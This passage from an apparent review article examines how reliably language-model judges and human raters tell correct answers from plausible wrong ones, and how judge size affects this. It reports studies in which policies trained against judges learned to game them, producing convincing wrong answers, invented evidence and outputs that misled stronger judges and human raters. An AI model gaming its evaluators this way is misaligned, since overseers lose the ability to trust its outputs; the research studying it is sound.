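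The calculation depends on small groups of 75 to 120 arguments each. The model misjudged only two of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, so a couple of different verdicts would change d′ noticeably. Treating the arguments as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 0.2 to 2.0 for the difference in d′ and 0.7 to 1.5 for the difference in c. The true uncertainty is larger, because the arguments reuse ten sets of terms. The same calculation is impossible for Qwen2.5-32B, because it accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion and z is infinite at 100%.

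The question would be easier to settle for models than it has been for people. An open model assigns probabilities to "valid" and "invalid" before it answers, so a researcher can draw the whole curve without asking for confidence ratings. JUPE's four labels would also give several points on the curve for each judge, although Cai and colleagues reduced them to acceptance and rejection when they calculated d′ and c.

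## Whether human judges do the same, and what training against a judge produces

People's belief bias suggests that judging by plausibility isn't peculiar to language models. But people who rate model outputs rarely judge syllogisms, and the outputs often come with arguments in their favour. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how much such arguments change the ratings that people and models give the same answers.

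### How far arguments move people and models

The study used 100 commonsense questions, each with its official answer and one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and its official answer was the bedroom. Raters scored the plausibility of each answer as 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely). They saw the answer alone, with an argument for it, with an argument against it, or with both. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and the one against the bedroom was that many people share theirs.

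The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from 17 models. The questions came from two collections, 50 from each, and the table averages the results for the two. Each figure is the change from the average rating of the answer alone:

| | For, right answer | For, wrong answer | Against, right answer | Against, wrong answer | Both, right answer | Both, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
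| People | −0.35 | +0.46 | −1.24 | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.06 |
| OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.96 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.57 | +0.21 |
| Other models | +0.37 | +0.87 | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.34 | +0.26 |

Arguments in favour of an answer narrowed the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers at least as much for people as for models. People's gap shrank by 0.81 points, from 1.85 to 1.04, compared with 0.70 for OpenAI's models and 0.51 for the others. Arguments for wrong answers raised people's ratings by only about half a point, compared with nearly a full point for the models, but arguments in favour also lowered people's ratings of right answers.

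Surprisingly, an argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean it is only plausible. Some of the change could also be a difference between two groups of raters, because the human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. The models rated the answers in all four conditions, so comparing conditions is cleaner for them.

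The bigger caveat is that the study asked people to rate plausibility, so nobody was replacing a question about correctness with one about plausibility. A reader who is reminded that a dropped glass might land on a trampoline can reasonably rate a bounce as slightly more plausible. The study does show that fluent arguments from a model sway people too, even on everyday matters they know well.

### Human ratings as a standard

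Testing whether people mistake plausibility for correctness requires tasks with definite answers that raters can't easily find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in the three minutes raters had. The 35 raters were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write tests for it. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

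The readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, not much better than guessing between two answers. The students misjudged 31% of the programs. These figures are for models that had not yet been trained on approval.

The students' verdicts also correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). Their correlation with whether the program passed the two easiest tests was 0.59, so a judge that only ran those two tests would have matched the students better than a judge that was always right.

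This is a problem for anyone who assesses a judge by its agreement with people, because on hard tasks a high score may mean that the judge shares their mistakes. JudgeBench avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. Time pressure probably explains many of the raters' errors, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the official answers in the reading task. Ratings from people with the time and skill to check are a much better standard, but they are expensive, so developers often use quick ratings instead.

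### What training rewards when a judge makes mistakes

A judge's errors matter more when a developer uses its approval to train a model. Training then rewards a wrong answer that the judge accepts as much as a correct one, and the policy (the model being trained) produces more such wrong answers. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive.

The share of answers that the judge accepts depends on the policy's accuracy and on the judge's two rejection rates:

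acceptance = accuracy × (1 − IRR) + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − CRR)

A policy can therefore gain approval by getting more answers right, or by producing wrong answers that the judge is less likely to reject.

In Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, nearly all of the gain came from wrong answers. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and then trained on its verdicts. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In the run that Zhou describes in most detail, the judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones before training:

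0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

After training, the judge accepted about 96% of the correct answers and 90.6% of the wrong ones. Its d′, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. By contrast, the short explanations in JUPE mostly did not change d′.

Training changed the answers so that even the original judge accepted more of the wrong ones. Zhou tested this because the judge was the same model as the policy and could have become more lenient during training. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the inflated approval didn't appear.

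However, Zhou's setup left room for a large gap between acceptance and accuracy, because the policy had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 20 points for one that is right 80% of the time. When the policy reasoned in writing, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap after training was under nine points.

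### Models trained for human approval

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges two years earlier. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site and another trained on ratings of arguments like the ones in the task. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

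The people then judged 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training:

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

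Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the readers' verdicts were less accurate than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so neither group was putting in less effort. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote.

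For some time, this was a standard example of ordinary training teaching a model to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raised serious doubts about whether the training was ordinary. They found that the training code for the reading task cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward can depend only on how the argument sounds.

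Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer policy that could take in long texts, and gave both the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new policy but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from using the full passages.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but their paper hadn't mentioned it, and few developers would knowingly make a policy answer questions about a text it can't see.

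The critics reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. The finding that people accepted more wrong outputs after training therefore still holds for those outputs, but it is weak evidence that standard RLHF has this effect. The programming result is somewhat more reliable, although the experiment's code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original study and the partial replication suggest that what a policy learns depends a lot on whether it and its judge have the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

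### When a stronger judge marks the result

Many outputs, such as essays and advice, have no answer key, so researchers often use a stronger judge as the standard. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), and their results show the risk of doing so.

Their standard was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that scored outputs from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately and had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Others reasoned first, and the main ones had 4 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained policies from three different models against these judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' outputs on 1,000 new instructions.

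Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got worse when scored by gpt-oss-120b, even as its own judge's scores approached the maximum. With larger judges, the policies reached a higher peak and declined later, but no judge size up to 14 billion parameters prevented the decline.

The policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's standard. But the researchers found that the Llama 3.1 8B policy, which they examined most closely, got its high scores by misleading the judge in the same way throughout the roughly 100 outputs they read. The judge's prompt already included rules against such outputs, and adding more didn't help. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public creative writing benchmark, and scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5. It was trained against a judge with only 4 billion parameters, so training against a small judge can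 produce outputs that mislead much stronger judges.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 is chance, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 0.88 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.86.

This is only indirect evidence about the plausibility heuristic. The misleading outputs weren't convincing wrong answers like the one in the noisy channel problem, so they probably exploited some other weakness. The study does show that a stronger judge's approval can't replace checking whether the output meets the requirement.

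### Judge strength and generator strength

Wrong answers can become harder to catch even without training against a judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge all the answers. As the answering model got stronger, the judges rejected a smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of its correct ones.

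The more likely explanation for this seems to be that when strong models go wrong, their working contains fewer obvious mistakes. Strong models also tend to fail on harder questions, but the judges' success at rejecting wrong answers had no consistent relation to how hard the question was.

On questions of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On easy questions, problem-solving ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was no more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither improved the results much. Weaker models made more errors that a judge could catch, and removing the answers GPT-4o judged wrong closed three quarters of the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B.

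Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the size of the judge while training policies against it. The task was again school mathematics, and the judges answered only yes or no. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct answers before training began, which makes the rejection rates for wrong answers comparable. For a policy with half a billion parameters, the results were:

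| Judge | CRR before training (%) | CRR after 100–150 steps (%) | Policy's accuracy, before → after 150 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55 | 1 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74 | 14 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 | 53 | 33 → 33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55 | 9 | 33 → 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 24 | 33 → 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 57 | 1 | 33 → 2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73 | 11 | 33 → 21 |

In each family, the larger judge rejected more wrong answers at the start and kept more of that ability after training. The three Qwen2.5 judges are the best comparison because they share a generation, while the Llama and OLMo pairs each combine different releases. But size was a poor guide across families. After training, OLMo 2 7B rejected only 11% of the wrong answers, far fewer than Qwen2.5 7B.

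The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent, confident solutions that set up the problem incorrectly or made arithmetic errors. Wang sampled 40 answers for each Qwen2.5 judge, and only 9 to 12 of them contained arithmetic errors. In one, a boy draws 5 pictures and two friends draw 8 and 28. The policy works out each number correctly but adds them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge still answers "yes".

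Even the best judge only kept the accuracy of this half-billion-parameter policy from falling. The judge may not be the reason, because rewarding correct answers directly gave the policy no clear improvement either. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, the direct reward raised accuracy by about five points, but none of the judges produced a clear gain.

Wang also asked whether a judge's resistance depends on how much stronger it is than the policy or on the judge alone. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave way about three and a half times sooner against the half-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge did against the larger policy. The smaller judge had the greater size advantage over its policy, so this counts against the view that only the gap matters, but 12 combinations of judge and policy were too few to settle it. The study also covered only one task, with two to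 four runs per combination. Wang was the sole author and directed an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which did the computations and wrote the manuscript.

A judge's rejection rate is therefore a fact about the judge and the outputs together, and the two can change at the same time. The self-training experiment with Qwen3-4B shows how this can hide the benefit of a larger judge. Zhou gave the policy's answers from before and after training to larger models in the same family, which had played no part in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each rejected:

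| Judge | Answers from before training (%) | Answers from after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43 | 23 |

The larger judge did better in both columns. But a developer who trained the policy and then replaced the 4-billion-parameter judge with the 14-billion-parameter one would have gone from rejecting 35% of the wrong answers to rejecting 23%, and from rejecting about 4% of the correct answers to 7%. Even if larger judges are better at resisting plausible errors in a fixed set of outputs, that doesn't mean fewer errors will get past the judge as models grow, because the models that write the outputs are usually growing too.

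## The view that larger judges rely less on plausibility

A larger model usually knows more than a smaller one in the same family and solves more problems, so it should be better able to work out whether an answer is right and have less need to rely on how it sounds. Much of the evidence supports this view. Larger judges are clearly more accurate on the whole, but it is harder to show that plausibility influences them less, because a judge can get better at arithmetic, say, and still favour whichever answer cites a source.

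### Early evidence that size helps

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) built one of the first tests of whether models can find flaws in convincing answers. In their example, a shopper gets two four-packs of razors priced at $4 a pack. One of the packs is free, and she has a $2 coupon. The response's arithmetic is correct, but it includes the price of the free pack and so arrives at 75 cents a razor instead of 25 cents.

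The team took questions from three existing collections, covering school mathematics, programming and common misconceptions, and had Google's PaLM-2 models answer each one 64 or 100 times. For the mathematics and misconception questions, they used responses that gave the most common wrong answer. For programming, they used the wrong programs that passed the most tests. Where the task required reasoning, they also preferred responses with more steps. They mostly kept questions on which the models' answers were split between the right answer and a wrong one. This left about 3,000 responses, 1,000 from each collection.

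The judges analysed each response in writing and then gave a verdict. On mathematics and misconceptions, every model of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing, and only the largest PaLM-2 was clearly better. On programs, even that model was right only 54% of the time. Luo and colleagues concluded that the ability to critique appears only once a model is large enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on a single model. Apart from ChatGPT, which the team included only for reference, the judges had also not been trained to follow instructions, so the answers of some of the smaller ones may have understated their ability. Smaller judges have improved a lot since then. Wang's smallest judges, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, did clearly better than guessing on school mathematics before any policy had trained against them. That test was easier, because the wrong answers came from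 a very small model and nobody had selected them for being convincing, but there is clearly no fixed size below which judging fails.

Luo and colleagues also found an exception to the optimistic view. When PaLM-2 models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on mathematics, but models of every size performed close to chance on common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that a model's mistakes in mathematics are mostly slips it can catch on a second look, while its wrong answers about misconceptions come from false beliefs it still holds when it judges. If so, a larger judge will do better on misconceptions only if it no longer shares the false belief.

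*CriticBench* (2024), a different benchmark with the same name as Luo's, reported a similar overall trend. Stronger models were better critics, but weaker models could often judge the stronger models' answers accurately, sometimes better than the stronger models did.

### Comparing answers with a reference

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested an easier kind of judging, in which the judges could compare each response with a list of accepted answers. The responses came from nine models answering 400 trivia questions. People agreed almost perfectly on which responses were right, so when a judge disagreed with them, the judge was probably wrong.

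The researchers measured the judges' agreement with people using Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when two raters always agree. Human raters reached 0.96. Only GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 came close, with 0.87 or 0.88.

To see whether judges leaned towards acceptance, they assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability P_c, and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the answer. The share of wrong answers it accepts is then (1 − P_c) × P₊. The last column below applies that formula to their estimates:

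| Judge | Scott's π | P_c | P₊ | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9 |

The larger judge did better in Llama 3.1 but not in Llama 2, where it was less accurate and more lenient than the smaller one. Llama 2 70B marked many responses as correct that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". The P₊ values for these judges don't clearly support Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that leniency is more pronounced in small models. P₊ was the same for both sizes of Llama 3.1, and the larger one accepted fewer wrong answers because it was right more often.

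Even the best judges often accepted answers that were nearly right. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Llama 3 70B caught 97% and 23%. The judges could have checked these answers against the reference, which gave the full names. But some of the misses may reflect disagreement about how strict to be, and judges with a reference had little reason to rely on plausibility.

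### Making the worse answer more attractive

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence with JudgeBiasBench, introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They distinguish judgement errors, where a judge lacks the knowledge or skill to assess an answer, from judgement biases, where something irrelevant sways the judge. They measured bias by changing irrelevant features of answers while keeping the substance the same.

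They started with pairs of responses where people had already picked the better one. For seven of the twelve biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, adding an attractive feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. The features were length, citations, formatting, confidence, agreement with the user, cheerful tone and specific detail. In an example of the citation bias, one response correctly says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other says the opposite but cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)". The other five biases concern the order of the responses, a claim that most people prefer the worse one, a phrase that makes the second look like a correction of the first, and mentions of the writer's gender or race.

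Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the pairs in which the responses themselves had changed, and the team dropped those where the originally better response was no longer better. Two people reviewed 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs and found that 95% had the intended feature and that the originally better response was still better in 97%. The full benchmark has 4,504 pairs.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of a judge's correct choices that become wrong after the change:

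BSR = (choices that were right before and wrong after) / (choices that were right before)

Seven of the general-purpose judges gave these results. The last column is the overall change in accuracy, calculated from the published counts of choices that switched in each direction:

| Judge | Accuracy before (%) | BSR (%) | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
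| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 384 | 291 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 11.8 | 444 | 222 | −4.9 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 476 | 273 | −4.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.4 | 12.4 | 437 | 340 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 22.2 | 766 | 303 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 26.9 | 886 | 416 | −10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 |

The last column is useful because BSR also counts changes unrelated to bias. A judge that picks at random each time would be right about half the time, and half of those correct choices would become wrong on the second try, so its BSR would be 50% even though no feature had swayed it. Weaker judges tend to be less certain, so BSR can make them look more biased than they are. Random changes should go equally in both directions and mostly cancel out in the last column.

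The gap between strong and weak judges remains after this correction. Claude and Kimi-K2 lost about two points of accuracy, and the two small Qwen models lost about ten. The gap is also wide for the features closest to plausibility. Specific but irrelevant detail overturned 1.4% of Kimi-K2's correct choices, 1.7% of Claude's, 15.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 45.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Citations overturned 5.8%, 3.1%, 20.9% and 28.2%, in the same order. These differences are probably the best evidence that strong judges rely less on plausibility, and don't just know more.

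It is unclear how much of this is due to size. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2 are far larger than the two Qwen models, but their developers also trained them differently, and the sizes of the others are unknown. Zhou and colleagues attribute it partly to the ability to reason at length, but Kimi-K2, which they don't list among the models with advanced reasoning, had about the same BSR as o4-mini.

The study also found that judges of the same size can differ greatly in how much irrelevant features affect their judgements. Seven discriminative judges, which return only a score, had BSRs ranging from 11.4% to 26.6%, though all had about 8 billion parameters. Two of them, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, had nearly equal accuracy on the original pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but after the changes one lost 1.5 points and the other lost 14.2. The more robust one belongs to a series with more and cleaner preference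 data, which Zhou and colleagues think explains the difference.

### Bias-aware training at different sizes

The same team compared sizes directly, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model as a generative judge and as a discriminative judge. BSR fell noticeably as the generative judges got larger. It was low for the discriminative judges at every size and changed little. Accuracy rose with size for both kinds of judge, with and without the added features.

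Zhou and colleagues suggest that the discriminative curve is flat because even small discriminative judges learn to focus on quality. The judges' training compares a good response with several worse ones, some of which have the misleading features.

These curves support the optimistic view less than they seem to, because every judge had been trained to resist the biases in the test. For the 7-billion-parameter generative judge, this training reduced BSR from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without the biased examples reduced it only to 20.7%. The discriminative judge of that size reached 12.2%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training. A small judge with this training was therefore about as robust on this benchmark as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The curves show how size affects judges after this training, but few judges in use have had it.

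The trained judges were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the original ones. The 7-billion-parameter generative judge went from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% on the altered ones, and the discriminative judge went from 75.5% to 80.5%. If they had simply learned to ignore the added features, their accuracy should have been about the same on both. In the training data, features such as citations and confident wording were added only to worse responses, so the judges probably learned to count these features against a response. That rule works on JudgeBiasBench, where the features are also mostly in the worse response, but it could fail when a correct answer is confident and cites its sources. Some of the fall in BSR with size might come from larger models learning this rule better.

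### Thirty-seven judges and one set of human labels

Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested a much wider range of models in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. They used five judging prompts with 37 models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters plus several commercial ones. The judges had to decide, for instance, whether an output was harmful, revealed personal information or agreed with a reference answer.

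Larger judges generally did better. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and open models with 32 billion parameters or more also agreed closely with the human labels. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped the larger judges more, and often didn't help the smaller ones. The researchers also rated more of the larger judges' explanations as high quality, up to 98% for GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, compared with 80% to 86% for Qwen2.5 7B.

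There were exceptions. Qwen2.5 14B did about as well as much larger models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The way the researchers selected models makes the effect of size harder to determine. They first removed most models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer because these couldn't reliably produce the required output format, which is weak evidence about their judgement. They then kept models of up to 9 billion parameters if they reached an F1 of 0.85, but required more than 0.9 from larger ones. As a result, they kept Gemma 2 9B and excluded Gemma 2 27B, although the larger model may well have scored higher. A single person labelled all 534 items, and the researchers didn't vary how plausible the outputs were. The study therefore supports the claim that larger judges are more accurate, but it doesn't test whether they rely less on plausibility.

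### Comparing sizes within a family

Two of the studies discussed earlier varied plausibility and also tested several sizes from the same families. In the syllogism experiments of Bertolazzi and colleagues, the models had these content effects (CE) when they answered without reasoning, where 0 means that believability made no difference:

| Family | Smallest | | | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.418 | 14B: 0.361 | | 32B: 0.348 |
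| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.194 | 8B: 0.218 | 14B: 0.213 | 32B: 0.063 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.213 | 12B: 0.129 | | 27B: 0.182 |

In every family, the largest model has a smaller content effect than the smallest model. But only in Qwen2.5 does the effect shrink at every step, and most of that drop comes between 7 and 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3 the effect changes little until the largest model, where it drops by more than two thirds. In Gemma 3 the middle model has the smallest effect.

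Many of these differences are small for the number of arguments tested. If the arguments are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B is about 0.09, which is larger than the difference. The uncertainty should be somewhat lower because the models all judged the same arguments, but Qwen3-32B is the only one of the three largest models that clearly improves on the smallest in its family.

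Results on JUPE, the benchmark from Cai and colleagues, are similar. The next table shows the percentage of wrong answers (CRR) and correct answers (IRR) that each judge rejected, first without an explanation and then with a plain one. The last column gives the change in the criterion c, calculated from these rates. A more negative value means a larger shift towards acceptance.

| Judge | CRR (%) | Change in CRR (points) | IRR (%) | Change in c |
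|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7 → 27.1 | −39.6 | 60.7 → 23.8 | −1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 → 17.7 | −22.9 | 20.7 → 4.8 | −0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 → 26.0 | −17.8 | 27.4 → 9.5 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.4 → 38.5 | −16.9 | 46.3 → 35.7 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.9 → 21.9 | −25.0 | 28.6 → 10.7 | −0.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.6 → 30.2 | −10.4 | 33.3 → 17.9 | −0.38 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 → 10.4 | −31.3 | 19.0 → 4.8 | −0.92 |
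| InternVL3.5-14B | 33.3 → 28.4 | −4.9 | 22.6 → 12.0 | −0.28 |

The largest judge in each family is the least affected by explanations, as measured by the change in CRR. Qwen3-VL improves with each increase in size, but in Gemma 3 the middle model is the most affected, even though it had the smallest content effect on syllogisms. There are only 96 wrong answers, so a difference of ten points between two judges could easily be due to chance. The gaps within Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are probably real, but the gap between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models may not be.

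### Different starting points

The size of a fall in CRR also depends on where a judge starts. Without explanations, Qwen3-VL-2B rejected two thirds of the wrong answers, more than any other judge in the study, but it also rejected 61% of the correct ones. It rejected most answers and could hardly tell right from wrong (its d′ was about 0.16), so its CRR could fall a long way without any loss of ability to check answers.

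When shown an explanation, the 2-billion-parameter judge rejected 27.1% of the wrong answers and the 32-billion-parameter judge rejected 26.0%. Someone who always shows the judge an explanation would therefore catch no more wrong answers by switching to the larger one. They would reject fewer correct answers, since the larger judge rejected 9.5% of those and the smaller one rejected 23.8%.

A larger judge sometimes looks worse because it rejected more wrong answers to begin with. An explanation lowered CRR by 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.2 points for GPT-5.4 mini. But without the explanation, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 17.7% of the wrong answers, half as many as GPT-5.4, so its CRR had less room to fall. Each model lost nearly a quarter of its correct rejections, and c fell by a similar amount, 0.15 for GPT-5.4 and 0.19 for GPT-5.4 mini.

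The criterion c gives a fairer comparison because it also uses the correct answers and accounts for rates near 0% or 100% having less room to change. On this measure, the ordering in Qwen3-VL and the large gap in InternVL3.5 remain. But the apparent advantage of Gemma 3 27B over Gemma 3 4B disappears, since c falls by 0.38 for the 27B model and 0.35 for the 4B model.

CE has a similar problem, because a judge that is almost always right can't have a large CE. If A is its average accuracy over the four groups of arguments, CE can't exceed 2 × (1 − A). For a judge with 95% accuracy, the limit is 0.10. A judge that guesses will also have a CE near 0. A low CE in a small model might therefore mean that plausibility has little effect on its judgements or that the model can't do the task, and readers need its accuracy to tell which.

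Qwen2.5-32B's CE was close to 0.368, the highest value possible given its accuracy, so its size had done little to stop belief from affecting its verdicts.

In both studies, differences between families are as large as the differences that size makes within them. For example, Qwen3-4B has a smaller content effect than Qwen2.5-32B. In JUPE, explanations lowered c by 0.35 for Gemma 3 4B and by 0.60 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The Gemma model wasn't the better judge, however, since with explanations it still rejected 36% of the correct answers and could barely tell them from the wrong ones.

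## The view that size does not remove the heuristic, and can strengthen it

A larger model is usually better at judging whether an answer is right, but Kauf and colleagues found that it also tends to be better at judging what is plausible. It may therefore favour a plausible wrong answer more strongly than a model that can't tell plausible answers from implausible ones.

The noisy channel problem shows how this could happen. A very small model that can't use the capacity formula would pick at random between the wrong answer of 0.7925 bits and the correct answer of 0.5. A bigger model that can recognise the formula and check the arithmetic would pick 0.7925, because the arithmetic is correct. An even bigger model might also take into account that the power limit includes the noise, and pick 0.5. Accuracy would fall from the first model to the second and rise again with the third.

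When the answer that sounds right is wrong, the effect of size depends on whether a model's sense of what sounds right improves faster than its ability to check. On most problems the answer that sounds right is right, so both improvements help. Average scores can therefore rise with size while scores on the misleading problems fall.

### Do larger models know better what is plausible?

*PROBELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models rank statements by plausibility. One example is Marcelo, a Brazilian footballer who had played for a Spanish club since 2007 and received Spanish citizenship in July 2011. A model whose training data ended the day before he received it couldn't have known about his citizenship, but it could have worked out that "Marcelo is Spanish" was more plausible than "Marcelo is Chinese".

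The team collected facts that editors added to Wikidata, a public database, after each model's training data ended. They treated each new fact as the most plausible statement and generated ten less plausible ones by swapping in other names or attributes. The models ranked all 11 by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the words a higher probability. The plausibility score averages three measures of ranking quality over three prompt formats.

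The team also gave the models several existing tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. It measures how much probability a model assigns to true answers rather than false ones.

| Model | Plausibility score | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 35.9 | 50.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 58.5 | 35.9 |
| GPT-2 124M | 39.0 | 40.7 |
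| GPT-2 1.5B | 45.5 | 38.5 |
| BLOOM 560M | 30.6 | 42.4 |
| BLOOM 7B | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| OLMo 1B | 45.1 | 32.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 52.5 | 35.9 |
| Llama 7B | 40.7 | 34.1 |

Within each family, the larger model ranked plausibility better, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Pythia 2.8B beat all three models with 7 billion parameters, and even Pythia 160M beat two of them, though they are more than 40 times larger. The families ranked different statements because their training data ended at different times, but the order of the models stayed fairly similar when the team tested them on the same periods.

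In Pythia, GPT-2 and BLOOM, the larger models were better at ranking plausibility but worse at preferring true answers over common misconceptions on TruthfulQA. On ordinary school science questions, the larger model did better in all four families. We would expect this pattern if larger models learn what people tend to say before they learn when people are wrong. The pattern also fits Luo and colleagues' finding that larger PaLM-2 models were no better at judging their own answers about misconceptions.

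Pythia 14M probably knows so little that it splits its probability about evenly between true and false answers, so its result does not show that it is the most truthful of the ten. The larger OLMo model did better than the smaller one on both tests. All of these models are old and small by current standards. Yuan and colleagues used the comparison to show that ranking plausibility and knowing facts are different skills, not to test whether one interferes with the other.

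### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Performance that gets worse as models get larger is called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that show it, and described 11 such tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

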